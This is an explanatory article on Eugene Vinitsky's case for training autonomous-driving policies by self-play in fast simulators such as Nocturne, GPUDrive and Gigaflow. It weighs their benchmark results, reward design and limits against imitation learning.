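# Eugene Vinitsky's case for self-play in autonomous driving

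## The position and the first fast simulators, 2022 to 2024

A self-driving car needs a policy, a function that turns what the car observes into an action such as steering or braking. The policy is usually a neural network, and developers commonly train it on recordings of people driving. Eugene Vinitsky, an assistant professor in civil engineering at New York University, argues that a robust policy can instead be learned with little or no human driving data, by putting many copies of it into a very fast traffic simulator and letting them learn from scratch to drive among each other. In a 2025 podcast, Interconnects' *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving*, Vinitsky stated the extreme version of this claim, human-level driving without human-level data, then qualified it because the result holds only in simulation, where researchers have limited means of measuring human-level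 driving. The evidence they discussed came from Gigaflow, an Apple simulator. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) reports that a policy learned there from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving.

### The driving stack and self-play

Engineers commonly divide a self-driving car's software into a "stack" of four parts. Perception uses camera, lidar and radar signals to locate the road, the cars and the people. Prediction estimates where those cars and people will go next. Planning uses the predictions to choose a trajectory, and control works the steering, throttle and brakes so that the car follows it. Vinitsky's argument concerns the last three parts, of which control matters least because engineers already know how to make a car follow a given path. Since the argument doesn't concern perception, a simulator built for this purpose can skip images and give the policy a list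 of positions and speeds, which is a large part of why it can run fast.

The training method is reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of the world, acts, and sometimes receives a reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, the reward for reaching a destination eight seconds from now counts for about 45 percent of the same reward received immediately. Because nobody tells the agent which action was right, it has to learn from the consequences, which takes a great deal of experience.

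Most of this work uses an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. The current policy drives for a while, and PPO estimates an "advantage" A for each action, meaning how much better the outcome was than the policy's average in that situation. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, in small steps. If r is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of min(rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), where "clip" keeps r between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than 20 percent does not increase this average any further. After a few passes over a batch of driving data, PPO discards it and collects a new one. This keeps learning stable but requires a constant supply of new driving data.

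In self-play, copies of the policy being trained drive the other cars in the simulator. Vinitsky defines self-play as "anything where an agent plays a copy of itself", though he grants that specialists disagree about the boundaries. It is attractive because the copies improve along with the learner, so training gets harder without anyone designing a curriculum. Self-play has produced superhuman play in Go and chess, where winning defines good play. Driving has no such score. A driving policy's reward depends on whom it meets, and the finished car will meet humans, whom nobody can simulate well enough to practise against. Copies of one policy may also settle on conventions that are foreign to people. The claim that self-play can produce a policy fit for human traffic is therefore surprising and needs its own evidence.

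### The case against relying on imitation

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy learns from recorded examples to predict human actions from observations. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes this as ordinary supervised learning. Vinitsky's informed impression in 2025 was that almost everyone in the industry had gone "all in" on imitation learning and that many companies had wound down their reinforcement learning teams. Vinitsky disclaimed inside knowledge of Waymo but guessed that it used a hand-designed cost function with some human data mixed in. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026), which reports on a system that departs from imitation, also describes most end-to-end driving systems as imitators of human logs.

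The technical objection begins with a mismatch between training and use, called covariate shift. A cloned policy learns from situations that a human driver got into, but once it drives, it gets into situations of its own making. If it steers a little too far left, the car sits off the centre of the lane, where the human rarely was. The data offer few examples of what to do there, so the next prediction is somewhat worse and the car drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) described how one mistake can lead a learner to observations quite unlike the expert's, so that errors compound. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) concludes that a low error on recorded data is necessary but does not show that a policy can drive.

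Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong. A one-minute drive has 600 decisions. If the car recovers at once from every mistake, it makes 0.6 bad decisions on average. If it never recovers, every decision from the first mistake onward is lost, an average of about 149 decisions, or 15 seconds of the drive. Over ten minutes, or 6,000 decisions, the average is 6 bad decisions with immediate recovery and roughly 5,000 lost decisions without recovery.

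*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the general bound, which goes back to Ross and Bagnell. With error rate ε and H decisions, the loss relative to the expert is at most of the order of min{H, εH²}, so doubling the length of a drive can quadruple the loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that the underlying inequality is tight for decision problems with as few as three states, so the worst case can occur. A cloned driver may do better, because human drivers also drift and correct themselves, and a policy can learn from those corrections. How much its errors compound on an actual road is an empirical question.

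More data would cover more situations, but useful data are scarce. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, observe that most recorded driving is uninteresting and that collecting rare, dangerous scenes is expensive and unsafe. Vinitsky roughly estimates that a crash happens every 20,000 to 100,000 miles and a fatal one about every 100 million. At those rates, the 5.6 million miles that Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used at Waymo for *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* would contain between 56 and 280 crashes and very probably no fatal one. Waymo's safety drivers, who produced the data, also presumably crash less than most people. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, which Vinitsky co-wrote, add that such datasets often give no closed-loop feedback, meaning that the policy never encounters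 the results of its own actions.

One popular approach is to learn the simulator itself. A company collects a lot of driving data, trains a "world model" to predict how traffic unfolds, and then uses reinforcement learning to improve its own car inside that model. Vinitsky argues in the podcast that this training can be no better than the model's imitation of human drivers, because the model has to control the other cars. If that imitation were robust, the company could use it to drive its own car and would hardly need reinforcement learning. Vinitsky thinks no existing model is that good. Self-play avoids the problem by having copies of the learner drive the other cars.

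The argument is strong against anyone who expects a world model to produce competent human traffic without extra work. It is weaker against more modest uses, because a model may be accurate enough in ordinary traffic to train a car that is more careful than the average human the model imitates. In that case, reinforcement learning would still add something. Self-play also lacks human drivers, since it trains the learner among copies of itself. Researchers using either approach must show that a policy trained among imperfect substitutes for human drivers can cope with real ones.

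### What imitation has in its favour

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, including Vinitsky, acknowledge in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that imitation needs no hand-written reward. This matters because nobody can write down good driving as a formula. Recordings of human driving already contain the norms, such as how long to wait at a junction and how much room to leave a cyclist. Vinitsky concedes that some norms will never emerge from self-play, because the meaning of a stop sign, for example, is a human invention that the designer has to put into the reward.

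Imitation also improves with scale, and the best evidence comes from Waymo. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers. Prediction error fell as a power law of training compute. Their fitted exponents imply that the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. They then gave the models a route to follow and let them drive in simulated 30-second scenes, among a mix of replayed and imitation-trained road users. Failures also fell as compute increased, with a scene counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

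That result bears directly on the covariate shift objection because the policies had to keep driving after their own errors. Earlier studies had often found that accuracy on recordings was a poor predictor of driving performance. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared different designs, whereas theirs varied only the scale. Their evidence is limited because the failure count combines collisions with departures from human pace, and because the fitted curves flatten toward a constant, which may reflect the data or may be a true lower limit. They also found that the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computing, and they suspect that driving needs more data to capture its less common situations. Vinitsky could cite this in support of self-play.

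Imitation policies also suffer from the "copycat" or inertia problem, which more data alone does not fix. In most recorded driving, a car's speed barely changes from one moment to the next, so a policy can score well by carrying on as before. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes how such a policy brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The paper addresses this using only imitation learning. The network first learns to interpret camera images without knowing its own speed, then receives the speed in a second stage and target points along the route in a third. With about 1,800 hours of public data, one model trained this way performed on par with the best imitation-only policies on six benchmarks.

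The shortcut is hard to remove, however. *Aero-VPA* (2026), which concerns drones, reports that when the designers withheld the last velocity command from the policy, it relied on the measured velocity instead. Reinforcement learning has a clear advantage here in principle, because a reward for arriving without a crash gives no credit for repeating the previous action. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, including Vinitsky, fairly summarize the field's experience in the December 2026 post *Announcing OpenGigaflow*: rule-based and imitation-trained planners work well in regular driving and struggle in new scenarios.

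### Nocturne and GPUDrive

Self-play needed billions of steps of experience, and the simulators available in 2022 were too slow. Many of them drew a camera image for every driver at every step. *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) instead computes geometrically which objects each driver can see and lists them. Each driver can turn its head and sees a cone 120 degrees wide and 80 metres deep, except for whatever other vehicles hide. The simulator is two-dimensional and takes its scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic recordings. Every car follows its recorded human path for the first second. The policy then has eight seconds to bring its car to the human driver's final position, speed and heading.

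Nocturne's designers dropped every scene with traffic lights, because the recording car had often not seen enough of the lights to establish their state. They also removed pedestrians and cyclists, whose movement they considered hard to model. Of 487,004 recordings, 134,453 remained, mostly of roundabouts, junctions without signals, larger roads and car parks.

They trained one shared policy with an asynchronous form of PPO for three billion steps, which took about two days on one GPU and ten CPUs. On 200 held-out scenes, 71.7 percent of its vehicles reached their goals and 20.3 percent hit another vehicle or a road edge. With behavioural cloning, 25.3 percent reached their goals and 38.2 percent collided. The comparison was uneven because the cloned policy learned from 1,000 scene files in about three hours, while the self-play policy had 10,000 files, two days and an extra reward for progress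 toward the goal. Under the self-play policy, vehicles whose recorded paths crossed those of others more often collided more and reached their goals less. The policy had learned to reach destinations but had not learned to negotiate with other drivers, which self-play is supposed to teach.

Simulator speed limited any attempt to do better. Cornelisse and colleagues recall an earlier driving project in which 140 million steps over 200 scenes took five days on a simulator that ran at 2,000 steps per second.

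*GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024), with Vinitsky as senior author, moved the whole simulation onto a graphics processor, which runs hundreds of separate traffic scenes in parallel. It thins out the points that describe straight stretches of road, leaving 10 to 15 times fewer, and checks for collisions only between objects close enough to touch. It uses the same Waymo recordings, over 100,000 scenes, and brings back pedestrians and cyclists. A driver can observe everything within a radius, what a lidar would detect, or a human-like cone of vision, but there are still no camera images. The first version also has no map of lanes, so a designer cannot easily reward a car for keeping to the middle of one. About 2 percent of goals are unreachable because of errors in the data, such as a car park exit marked as a solid edge.

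The headline speed is over a million steps per second, with a peak of 2.3 million, counting every road user, including parked cars. A step is a tenth of a second for one road user, so a billion steps make a little over three years of driving. The time needed to simulate them depends heavily on which road users one counts.

| Simulator and measure | Steps per second | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
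| Nocturne, headline speed | 2,000 | 5.8 days |
| Nocturne, the 2022 training run on ten CPUs | about 17,000 | 16 hours |
| GPUDrive, headline speed, all road users | 1,000,000 | 17 minutes |
| GPUDrive, only agents that need to move | 200,000 | 83 minutes |
| GPUDrive, complete training loop | 50,000 | 5.6 hours |

The figure in the last row comes from the laboratory's history of its simulators in *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). It includes the time the network needs to choose actions and learn from them, and it is well below the 200,000 to 500,000 that Kazemkhani and colleagues had reported for training. *PufferDrive 2.0* gives Nocturne's training speed as 2,000, so the gain is a factor of 25, not 500. The time to reach 80 percent of goals fell by a similar factor, from about 48 hours to 1.7. Kazemkhani and colleagues measured a larger gain, 200 to 300 times,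 on ten scenes that took Nocturne ten hours and GPUDrive under three minutes, but GPUDrive ran 50 worlds at once in that test and Nocturne ran one.

At 50,000 steps per second, the lowest of these estimates, one machine can match Waymo's 447,000 hours of driving in less than four days. However, an hour of driving among copies of a half-trained policy is less useful than an hour among people. GPUDrive's released agents reached 95 percent of their goals on a set of 1,000 scenes that they had trained on. Kazemkhani and colleagues judged this far below human ability and described the agents as extremely aggressive in pursuit of their goals.

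## Gigaflow and 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, 2025

GPUDrive had made self-play fast. With Gigaflow, a group at Apple that included Vinitsky used far more experience, about a trillion steps. Vinitsky recalls on Interconnects that about eight researchers and engineers spent a year and a half on it. The group published the results in February 2025 as *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*.

### The simulated world

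Gigaflow uses no recorded traffic. Its roads come from eight maps in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and the maps contain 136 km of lanes in total. The team stretched, sheared and mirrored them to make 128 variants. Eight GPUs run 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 agents. Each agent starts at a random place on the road and gets a random destination, with up to three waypoints along the way. A trip can last six minutes, whereas the policy drives for eight seconds in a Nocturne scene.

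Every 0.3 seconds an agent chooses one of 12 actions, each combining one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three in sideways acceleration. It observes the nearby lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, and the driving distance to its goal, much as a satnav would supply it. It also observes the size, position and speed of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, but not where they are going.

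A single neural network with six million parameters controls every agent. Half of the parameters belong to the policy. The other half form a "critic", which predicts future reward so that PPO can calculate advantages, and which a finished car would not need. The policy's inputs include the agent's dimensions, so it can drive a lorry or a bicycle, or move a pedestrian. However, all agents follow one vehicle model, so pedestrians move like very small cars. *TerraZero* (2026) describes Gigaflow as the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving, but criticises its uniform dynamics and reliance on synthetic maps.

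### How the reward produces reckless and cautious drivers

The reward has nine terms, which later critics consider too many to tune by hand. In a method called reward conditioning, the simulator randomly draws most of the terms' weights for each agent at the start of each episode and feeds them to that agent's copy of the network.

| Term | Effect on the agent's reward | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
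| Goal | +1 for each waypoint or destination | Fixed, but the required precision varies from 2 to 12 metres |
| Collision | Penalty equal to the weight, plus 0.1 per metre per second of speed | 0 to 3 |
| Off-road | Penalty equal to the weight | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Penalty for each step with harsh acceleration, braking or cornering | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane | Small reward for keeping to the lane, penalty for driving against traffic | Varies up to a hundredfold |
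| Speed | Small reward for moving along the lane | Fixed |
| Reversing | Small penalty | Varies thirtyfold |
| Stop line | Penalty for crossing on a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Tiny penalty for each step in motion | Fixed |

Suppose an agent could take a short cut by driving for ten seconds in the oncoming lane at 15 metres per second. The penalty is about 0.0025 with the lowest lane weights and about 4 with the highest, compared with a reward of 1 for each goal. PPO therefore trains the network to take the short cut when its inputs contain low weights and to avoid it when they contain high ones, so wrong-way drivers do not have to be scripted.

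Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a ten-second wait at a red light reduces the value of the next goal by about 3 percent. At an empty junction, an agent with one goal ahead gains by running the light if its stop-line weight is below roughly 0.03. The team capped red lights at ten seconds during training because longer waits would have given agents with higher weights a reason to run them too.

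Even reckless agents have good reason not to crash. The penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second equals the reward for reaching between one and four goals, and since crashed cars stop where they are, the agent also cannot reach its remaining goals. The wrecks block the road, and Vinitsky says that other cars learn from this to drive around obstacles.

No agent can observe another's reward weights, so a policy that relied on an approaching car to give way would often crash. This bears on the worry that copies of one policy will settle on conventions foreign to people. Vinitsky's example is a private code in which a sequence of blinker flashes announces a left turn at 25 miles per hour. In the podcast, he argues that uncertainty about where others want to go, together with the need to avoid collisions, pushes the policy toward broadly good driving. The argument is plausible but incomplete.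 Hidden weights make it risky to rely on another driver's caution, but they still allow conventions that suit reckless and cautious drivers alike, such as who goes first at an unmarked junction.

The team scripted two kinds of bad driving. Up to 5 percent of agents sometimes fail to observe other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply for no reason. Training excludes these agents' own experience, so the policy learns to cope with them without learning to drive like them.

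It is less clear how much the driving styles differ. The team ran the policy with 200 random sets of weights through scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded traffic, and looked for the weights that best explained the differences between the resulting paths. The preferred position within the lane explained the most, followed by the precision required at goals. Neither the collision weight nor the stop-line weight was among the top six, so in those scenes the agents differed more in where they drove than in how recklessly. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found a clearer effect in a similar policy they trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In 49 percent of its collisions, one of the cars had a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range, compared with about 19 percent expected by chance.

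### Advantage filtering and the cost of a run

Most driving in self-play is uneventful, as it is in recorded data. When a car drives along an empty lane, the critic predicts the outcome well and the advantage of every action is close to zero. The policy learns almost nothing from such samples, yet each takes as much computing to process as a near miss.

Gigaflow's remedy is advantage filtering. After each round of driving, the algorithm finds the largest advantage, positive or negative, and averages its size with that of earlier rounds. It then discards every sample whose advantage is smaller than 1 percent of this average. If the average is 2, for example, it discards samples with advantages between −0.02 and 0.02. According to *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, this removes about 80 percent of samples over a full run and more than 90 percent early on. Training speed rose from 530,000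 to 1.2 million steps per second. To the team's surprise, the policy also performed better. Without the filter, it levelled off at a much lower score on one CARLA test and failed to reach up to 5 percent of its goals in time.

At that speed, one hour of training covers 7.2 million km, or 42 years of driving. The full run covered 1.6 billion km in just under ten days. At under $5 per million km, it cost less than $8,000, or at most about $4.20 for each of its 1,900 GPU-hours. This excludes salaries and the many earlier runs. Once the policy rarely crashed, many of the remaining incidents were caused by programming errors or by gaps in the simulated road surface, some less than a millimetre wide. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of their crashes and repaired the simulator.

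Tests during training support the claim that scale matters. In one, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway and the cars had to merge. After a billion steps, only the cars on the right got through. Merging appeared at five billion steps, was still unreliable at ten billion and worked for every car at 100 billion. A harder test, in which three streams of traffic merged without lights, took the full trillion steps. Nocturne's policy had trained for only three billion. The two simulators differ too much for a direct comparison, but the Gigaflow results suggest that Nocturne's training stopped too early for such skills to appear.

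### Results on three benchmarks

The team then tested one policy zero-shot on three benchmarks. CARLA's tests use routes of one to three kilometres with hand-designed hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. NuPlan and Waymax, a simulator for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, start from recorded scenes and run for 8 to 14 seconds. The scores below are out of 100.

| Test | Gigaflow | Earlier best | Method behind the earlier best |
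|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official testing routes | 93 | 90 | Hand-designed driver |
| CARLA, LAV | 99 | 92 | Hand-designed driver |
| CARLA, Longest6 | 92 | 83 | Hand-designed driver |
| nuPlan, Val14 with reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 | Diffusion-ES, a planner that uses a generative model |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 | Behavioural cloning |

The 7-point lead on LAV is weak evidence, because the hand-designed driver's score had a standard deviation of 9 points over three runs. The lead on nuPlan is small but much larger than the variation between runs. On Waymax, Gigaflow collided in 0.43 percent of scenes, compared with 4.59 percent for the cloned policy. The team devised the Waymax score itself, from progress, collisions and departures from the road. The recorded human drivers get at most 99.07 on it, slightly less than Gigaflow. But the recordings contain some apparent collisions and off-road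 driving, presumably because of labelling errors, so the score cannot rank drivers this close to its maximum.

Gigaflow's zero-shot result on nuPlan is still impressive, because the policy had never encountered a real map. Some nuPlan scenes come from Singapore, where people drive on the left, and the mirrored training maps probably helped there. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) scored 90.6 on the same test after training in nuPlan itself on 500 million samples, about a two-thousandth of Gigaflow's experience. Gigaflow scored about three points higher without training on nuPlan data.

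Only nuPlan and Waymax test Gigaflow's policy on new roads, since it had probably trained on CARLA's. Jaeger and colleagues converted the Longest6 test into a newer version with 36 routes, all in CARLA's towns 1 to 6, and some of those towns are almost certainly among Gigaflow's eight training maps. Sisask and colleagues suspect that their policy stopped in the middle of tight CARLA turns because, unlike Gigaflow, it had never trained on CARLA's maps. The CARLA scores thus measure how Gigaflow's policy handles new traffic, hazards and vehicle physics on roads it had driven in distorted form during training.

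Nor did the policy drive among people, although the abstract of *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* describes the recorded scenes as taking place "amidst human drivers". In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars start where real ones did, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model then sets their acceleration:

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap it tries to keep. The constant a limits its acceleration, and δ is usually 4. Such a car speeds up on an open road and brakes as the gap closes, but it does not negotiate. In Waymax it follows the path the human driver took, and in nuPlan it follows the centre of a lane.

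The team watched every collision. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or an invalid start, for example when another road user appeared inside the car. In four, a pedestrian on a fixed path walked into the car, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light. Waymax had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team attributed 104 to the benchmark's cars, some of which swerved into the policy's car, and 78 to scenes that began with a collision already happening. It judged that the policy was at fault in the remaining five and could have avoided them.

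The developers made these judgments about their own policy, though they released the videos. Sisask and colleagues provide some independent support. They reviewed 56 failures of their own policy in Waymax and blamed a fifth on vehicles that appeared inside or directly in front of the car. However, Gigaflow also left the road in 0.43 percent of Waymax scenes, or about 190, and the collision analysis does not cover those. Map errors may explain many of them, since the recorded humans have an off-road rate of 0.32 percent. In CARLA, Gigaflow's developers attribute 33 percent of infractions to gridlock among CARLA's own cars, 20 percent to pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road and 16 percent to imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights, which leaves almost a third outside these categories.

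### Does it drive like a person?

A policy can avoid collisions and still behave in ways that confuse people. *SPACeR* (2025) lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because policies that only maximise a reward may be unable to coordinate safely with humans.

The Gigaflow team measured realism with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and generates many versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The score reflects how probable the real behaviour is, given the generated versions, and combines nine measures such as speed, distance to other objects and collisions. Gigaflow scored 0.62, ahead of several models trained on human data. The best entry in the paper's comparison scored 0.66, and the recorded human behaviour scored 0.72.

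A policy that leaves every road user standing still scores 0.50 on this scale. Gigaflow's score is a little over half of the way from that baseline to the recorded humans' score, and the best imitation model's is about 70 percent of the way. Gigaflow is strongest at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, where the motionless policy also does well. On speed it scored 0.26, against 0.43 for that imitation model and 0.56 for the humans. It also matched human driving less closely in the Waymax test, where its car was on average 5.9 metres from where the human driver had been at the same moment, compared with 2.3 metres for the cloned policy. Some of Gigaflow's 0.62 also came from adjustments made for the challenge. A separate rule moved the pedestrians, and adding a little random noise to every position raised the score by two points.

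### The 17.5 years between incidents

The paper reports that a trained agent drives in simulation for 17.5 years without a break, covering over 3 million km at an average of about 20 km/h, before it has a collision or leaves the road. That distance is 3.6 times the paper's figure for human drivers in the United States, one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, and about 120 times its figure for human drivers in San Francisco, one crash per 24,800 km.

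The human figures differ by a factor of 33, which shows how much they depend on the roads and on what counts as a crash. Many minor collisions never reach a police report. Gigaflow's definition of an incident is stricter than the police one, which is unfair to the policy, but almost everything else about the test favoured it.

The team ran it in a modified version of the training environment, where all 50 agents in each world were copies of the policy. Every copy had the highest weights for collisions, leaving the road and red lights, so there were none of the reckless drivers present in training. The team removed the noise from the vehicles' movements, restored CARLA's regular traffic lights and let the agents act 15 times a second instead of about three. It also made each car appear 10 cm larger on every side to give the agents a safety margin. The smallest vehicle was 2 metres long and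 1.5 metres wide, so no road user was the size of a pedestrian or a cyclist.

Cautious partners matter because a crash between two attentive drivers usually requires both to fail. Suppose each driver fails to resolve one dangerous encounter in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the two crash in one encounter in a million. If one of them never gives way, the rate rises to one in a thousand. Copies of one policy probably share some weaknesses, which would make the effect smaller. Human drivers also cannot count on having 49 careful copies nearby.

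The Waymax results indicate roughly how much the figure depends on these conditions. Each of the 44,097 scenes covers less than 100 metres, so together they total less than 4,410 km. With five at-fault collisions, that is at least one per 880 km. This rate also isn't a fair estimate of everyday driving, because the scenes are full of merges and difficult turns, and poor perception data or erratic traffic contributed to the five collisions. Still, it is more than 3,000 times the rate in the self-play test, which counted every incident regardless of fault.

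The 17.5 years are good evidence for the paper's narrower claim that Gigaflow can simulate city traffic for very long periods without cars colliding. To the team's knowledge, no earlier simulator of independent agents had demonstrated this capability, which is useful to anyone who needs simulated traffic.

Vinitsky described the result more loosely in the podcast, calling the policy "insanely robust" because in simulation "it crashes once in a million miles". That is 10 to 50 times as far as Vinitsky estimated human drivers go between crashes. Vinitsky acknowledged in the same conversation that simulation is limited as a way to measure human-level driving, and those limits apply to this comparison. The paper makes no claim about physical roads. Vinitsky expected the policy to do "pretty okay" among human drivers if someone connected it to a good perception system, and wanted to try it with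 a safety driver in the car.

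## Counting collisions and adding human data, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, the month of the Gigaflow results, Vinitsky's group at New York University published a much smaller self-play experiment on recorded Waymo scenes, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025). The group wanted better "sim agents", the simulated road users that developers need for testing a self-driving system. When a test ends in a crash, developers have to find out whether their system or a sim agent caused it. If sim agents cause crashes in one scene in ten, developers waste a lot of time on false alarms. The group therefore aimed for reliability, meaning agents that do what their designer intended.

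### Three events to count

An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. As in Nocturne, its goal was the recorded car's final position, and it had nine seconds to get within two metres of it. The results are easy to interpret because the human drivers all reached those positions in that time, presumably with almost no collisions, so a perfect score should be possible. The reward did not depend on lanes, speed or comfort, and the experiment left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. Cars vanished when they reached their goals, which cleared the road for the others.

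The network had about 50,000 parameters, less than a hundredth of Gigaflow's, and trained in GPUDrive for one day on one GPU. On 10,000 unseen scenes, an average of 99.81 percent of cars reached their goals, 0.44 percent collided and 0.31 percent left the road. These averages include many cars that started next to their goals and only had to stay put. Among cars that had to drive more than two metres, 99.4 percent succeeded, 0.5 percent collided and 0.6 percent left the road. With at least 10,000 training scenes, the policy did about as well on new scenes as on the ones it had trained on.

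Each drive lasts nine seconds, so a collision rate of 0.5 percent, or one in 200 drives, means one collision every 30 minutes. At 30 miles per hour, that is one every 15 miles, over a thousand times as often as Vinitsky's estimate for human drivers. As with Gigaflow's Waymax results, the difficult scenes make the comparison somewhat unfair, but Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues also place their agents well below human ability.

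The failures were also spread thinly over many scenes. At least one car collided, left the road or missed its goal in 896 of the 10,000 scenes, or about 9 percent. If each car has a 0.9 percent chance of failing, between 8 and 9 percent of scenes with ten cars will include a failure. The failure rate per scene matters more than the rate per car to a developer who needs every car in a scene to drive correctly. Roundabouts, tight corners and crowded junctions caused many of the worst results.

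The group tested the agents on an unfamiliar task by moving the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes with 27 cars. Success fell from 100 to 53.5 percent. Few cars in the training data reverse or make a U-turn, and most of those that reverse are only leaving a parking space. Fifteen minutes of further training on the 13 scenes restored success to 100 percent, which shows that the policy can learn a new manoeuvre quickly. It does not show that the policy can then turn around in other scenes, because the group trained and tested on the same ones.

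### The claimed fifteenfold gain

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues also claim that self-play reduced collision and off-road rates at least 15-fold compared with two leading imitation models, BehaviorGPT and VBD. They report collision rates of 5 to 6 percent and off-road rates of 6 to 12 percent for those models. By their own figures, however, self-play reduced the collision rate only 11- to 14-fold, though it reduced the off-road rate 19- to 39-fold.

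The larger problem is that the imitation models' figures do not appear to be failure rates. *BehaviorGPT* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores of 0.954 for collisions and 0.935 for staying on the road, against 0.934 and 0.879 for VBD. Subtracting these from one gives 4.6 to 6.6 percent for collisions and 6.5 to 12.1 percent for leaving the road, close to the rates in the comparison. But *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) explains that each score, like the overall realism score, is a smoothed probability of the recorded outcome. One minus the score is close to a crash rate for a car that did not crash in the recording, but if the recording contains an apparent crash, a model loses points for avoiding it.

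The tasks differed too. Models in the challenge also control pedestrians and cyclists, and they don't receive each road user's destination. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured VBD's failure rates directly in *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation*. On 500 scenes chosen for their interactions, 2.5 percent of agents collided and 1.2 percent drove off the road. Those rates are about six and four times the self-play agents' rates, but the scenes were probably harder. Self-play may well have been more reliable, but the evidence does not support a factor of 15.

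### Why copies can agree on the wrong convention

All of these self-play rates come from traffic in which every car runs the same policy. A low rate there does not ensure that the policy can drive among people, and a game with two drivers shows why. They approach each other on a narrow road, and each keeps to its own left or its own right. With the rewards from the 2025 experiment, and assuming that a crash ends the trip, the outcomes are:

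| | Driver B keeps left | Driver B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A keeps left** | Both pass: 1 each | Crash: −0.75 each |
| **Driver A keeps right** | Crash: −0.75 each | Both pass: 1 each |

Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by switching alone, and so is both keeping right. If a share p of the other drivers keeps right, keeping right earns p − 0.75(1 − p) on average and keeping left earns (1 − p) − 0.75p, so keeping right is better whenever p is above one half. In self-play, training strengthens any slight lean to one side in the copies' random early behaviour until they all keep to that side. Either policy has a collision rate of zero among its own copies, but a car that keeps right and a car that keeps left crash every time they meet.

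Go and chess do not have this problem. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy that training finds is safe against any opponent. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, demonstrated the problem with ten agents in a simple traffic game. Separate training runs produced some groups that drove on the left and others that drove on the right. Agents did well within their own group and worse with agents that followed the other convention. When training included a few observed actions from the group an agent was going to join, the agent learned that group's convention.

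Choosing between two conventions takes very little information. In *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020), agents came closer to the desired convention with as few as two observation-action pairs, plus a set of actions without their observations. Driving involves many subtler conventions, such as who yields and how large a gap to leave. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that agents that drive among copies of themselves may pass much closer to each other than human comfort and reaction times allow.

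In their Nocturne experiment, 8.9 percent of pure self-play agents collided on 10,000 unseen scenes when copies drove the other cars. In human replay, where the other cars follow their recorded paths without reacting, 27.3 percent collided. Part of this increase is unavoidable because a replayed car will hit anything in its path. But a small penalty for departing from human behaviour, learned from 30 minutes of driving, reduced the collision rate in replay to 14.7 percent. The much better results in the paper's abstract, 93 percent of goals reached and 3 percent collisions, come from self-play on the 200 training scenes.

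### The human anchor

One alternative is to write the conventions into the reward, as Gigaflow's designers did with nine terms. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues criticise this approach as laborious, specific to one domain and brittle, because it is hard to know which reward will produce a given behaviour. An agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive there in reverse. A penalty for reversing fixes that, but the designer must set it low enough that cars can still back out of parking spaces, and each further oddity requires another term and weight.

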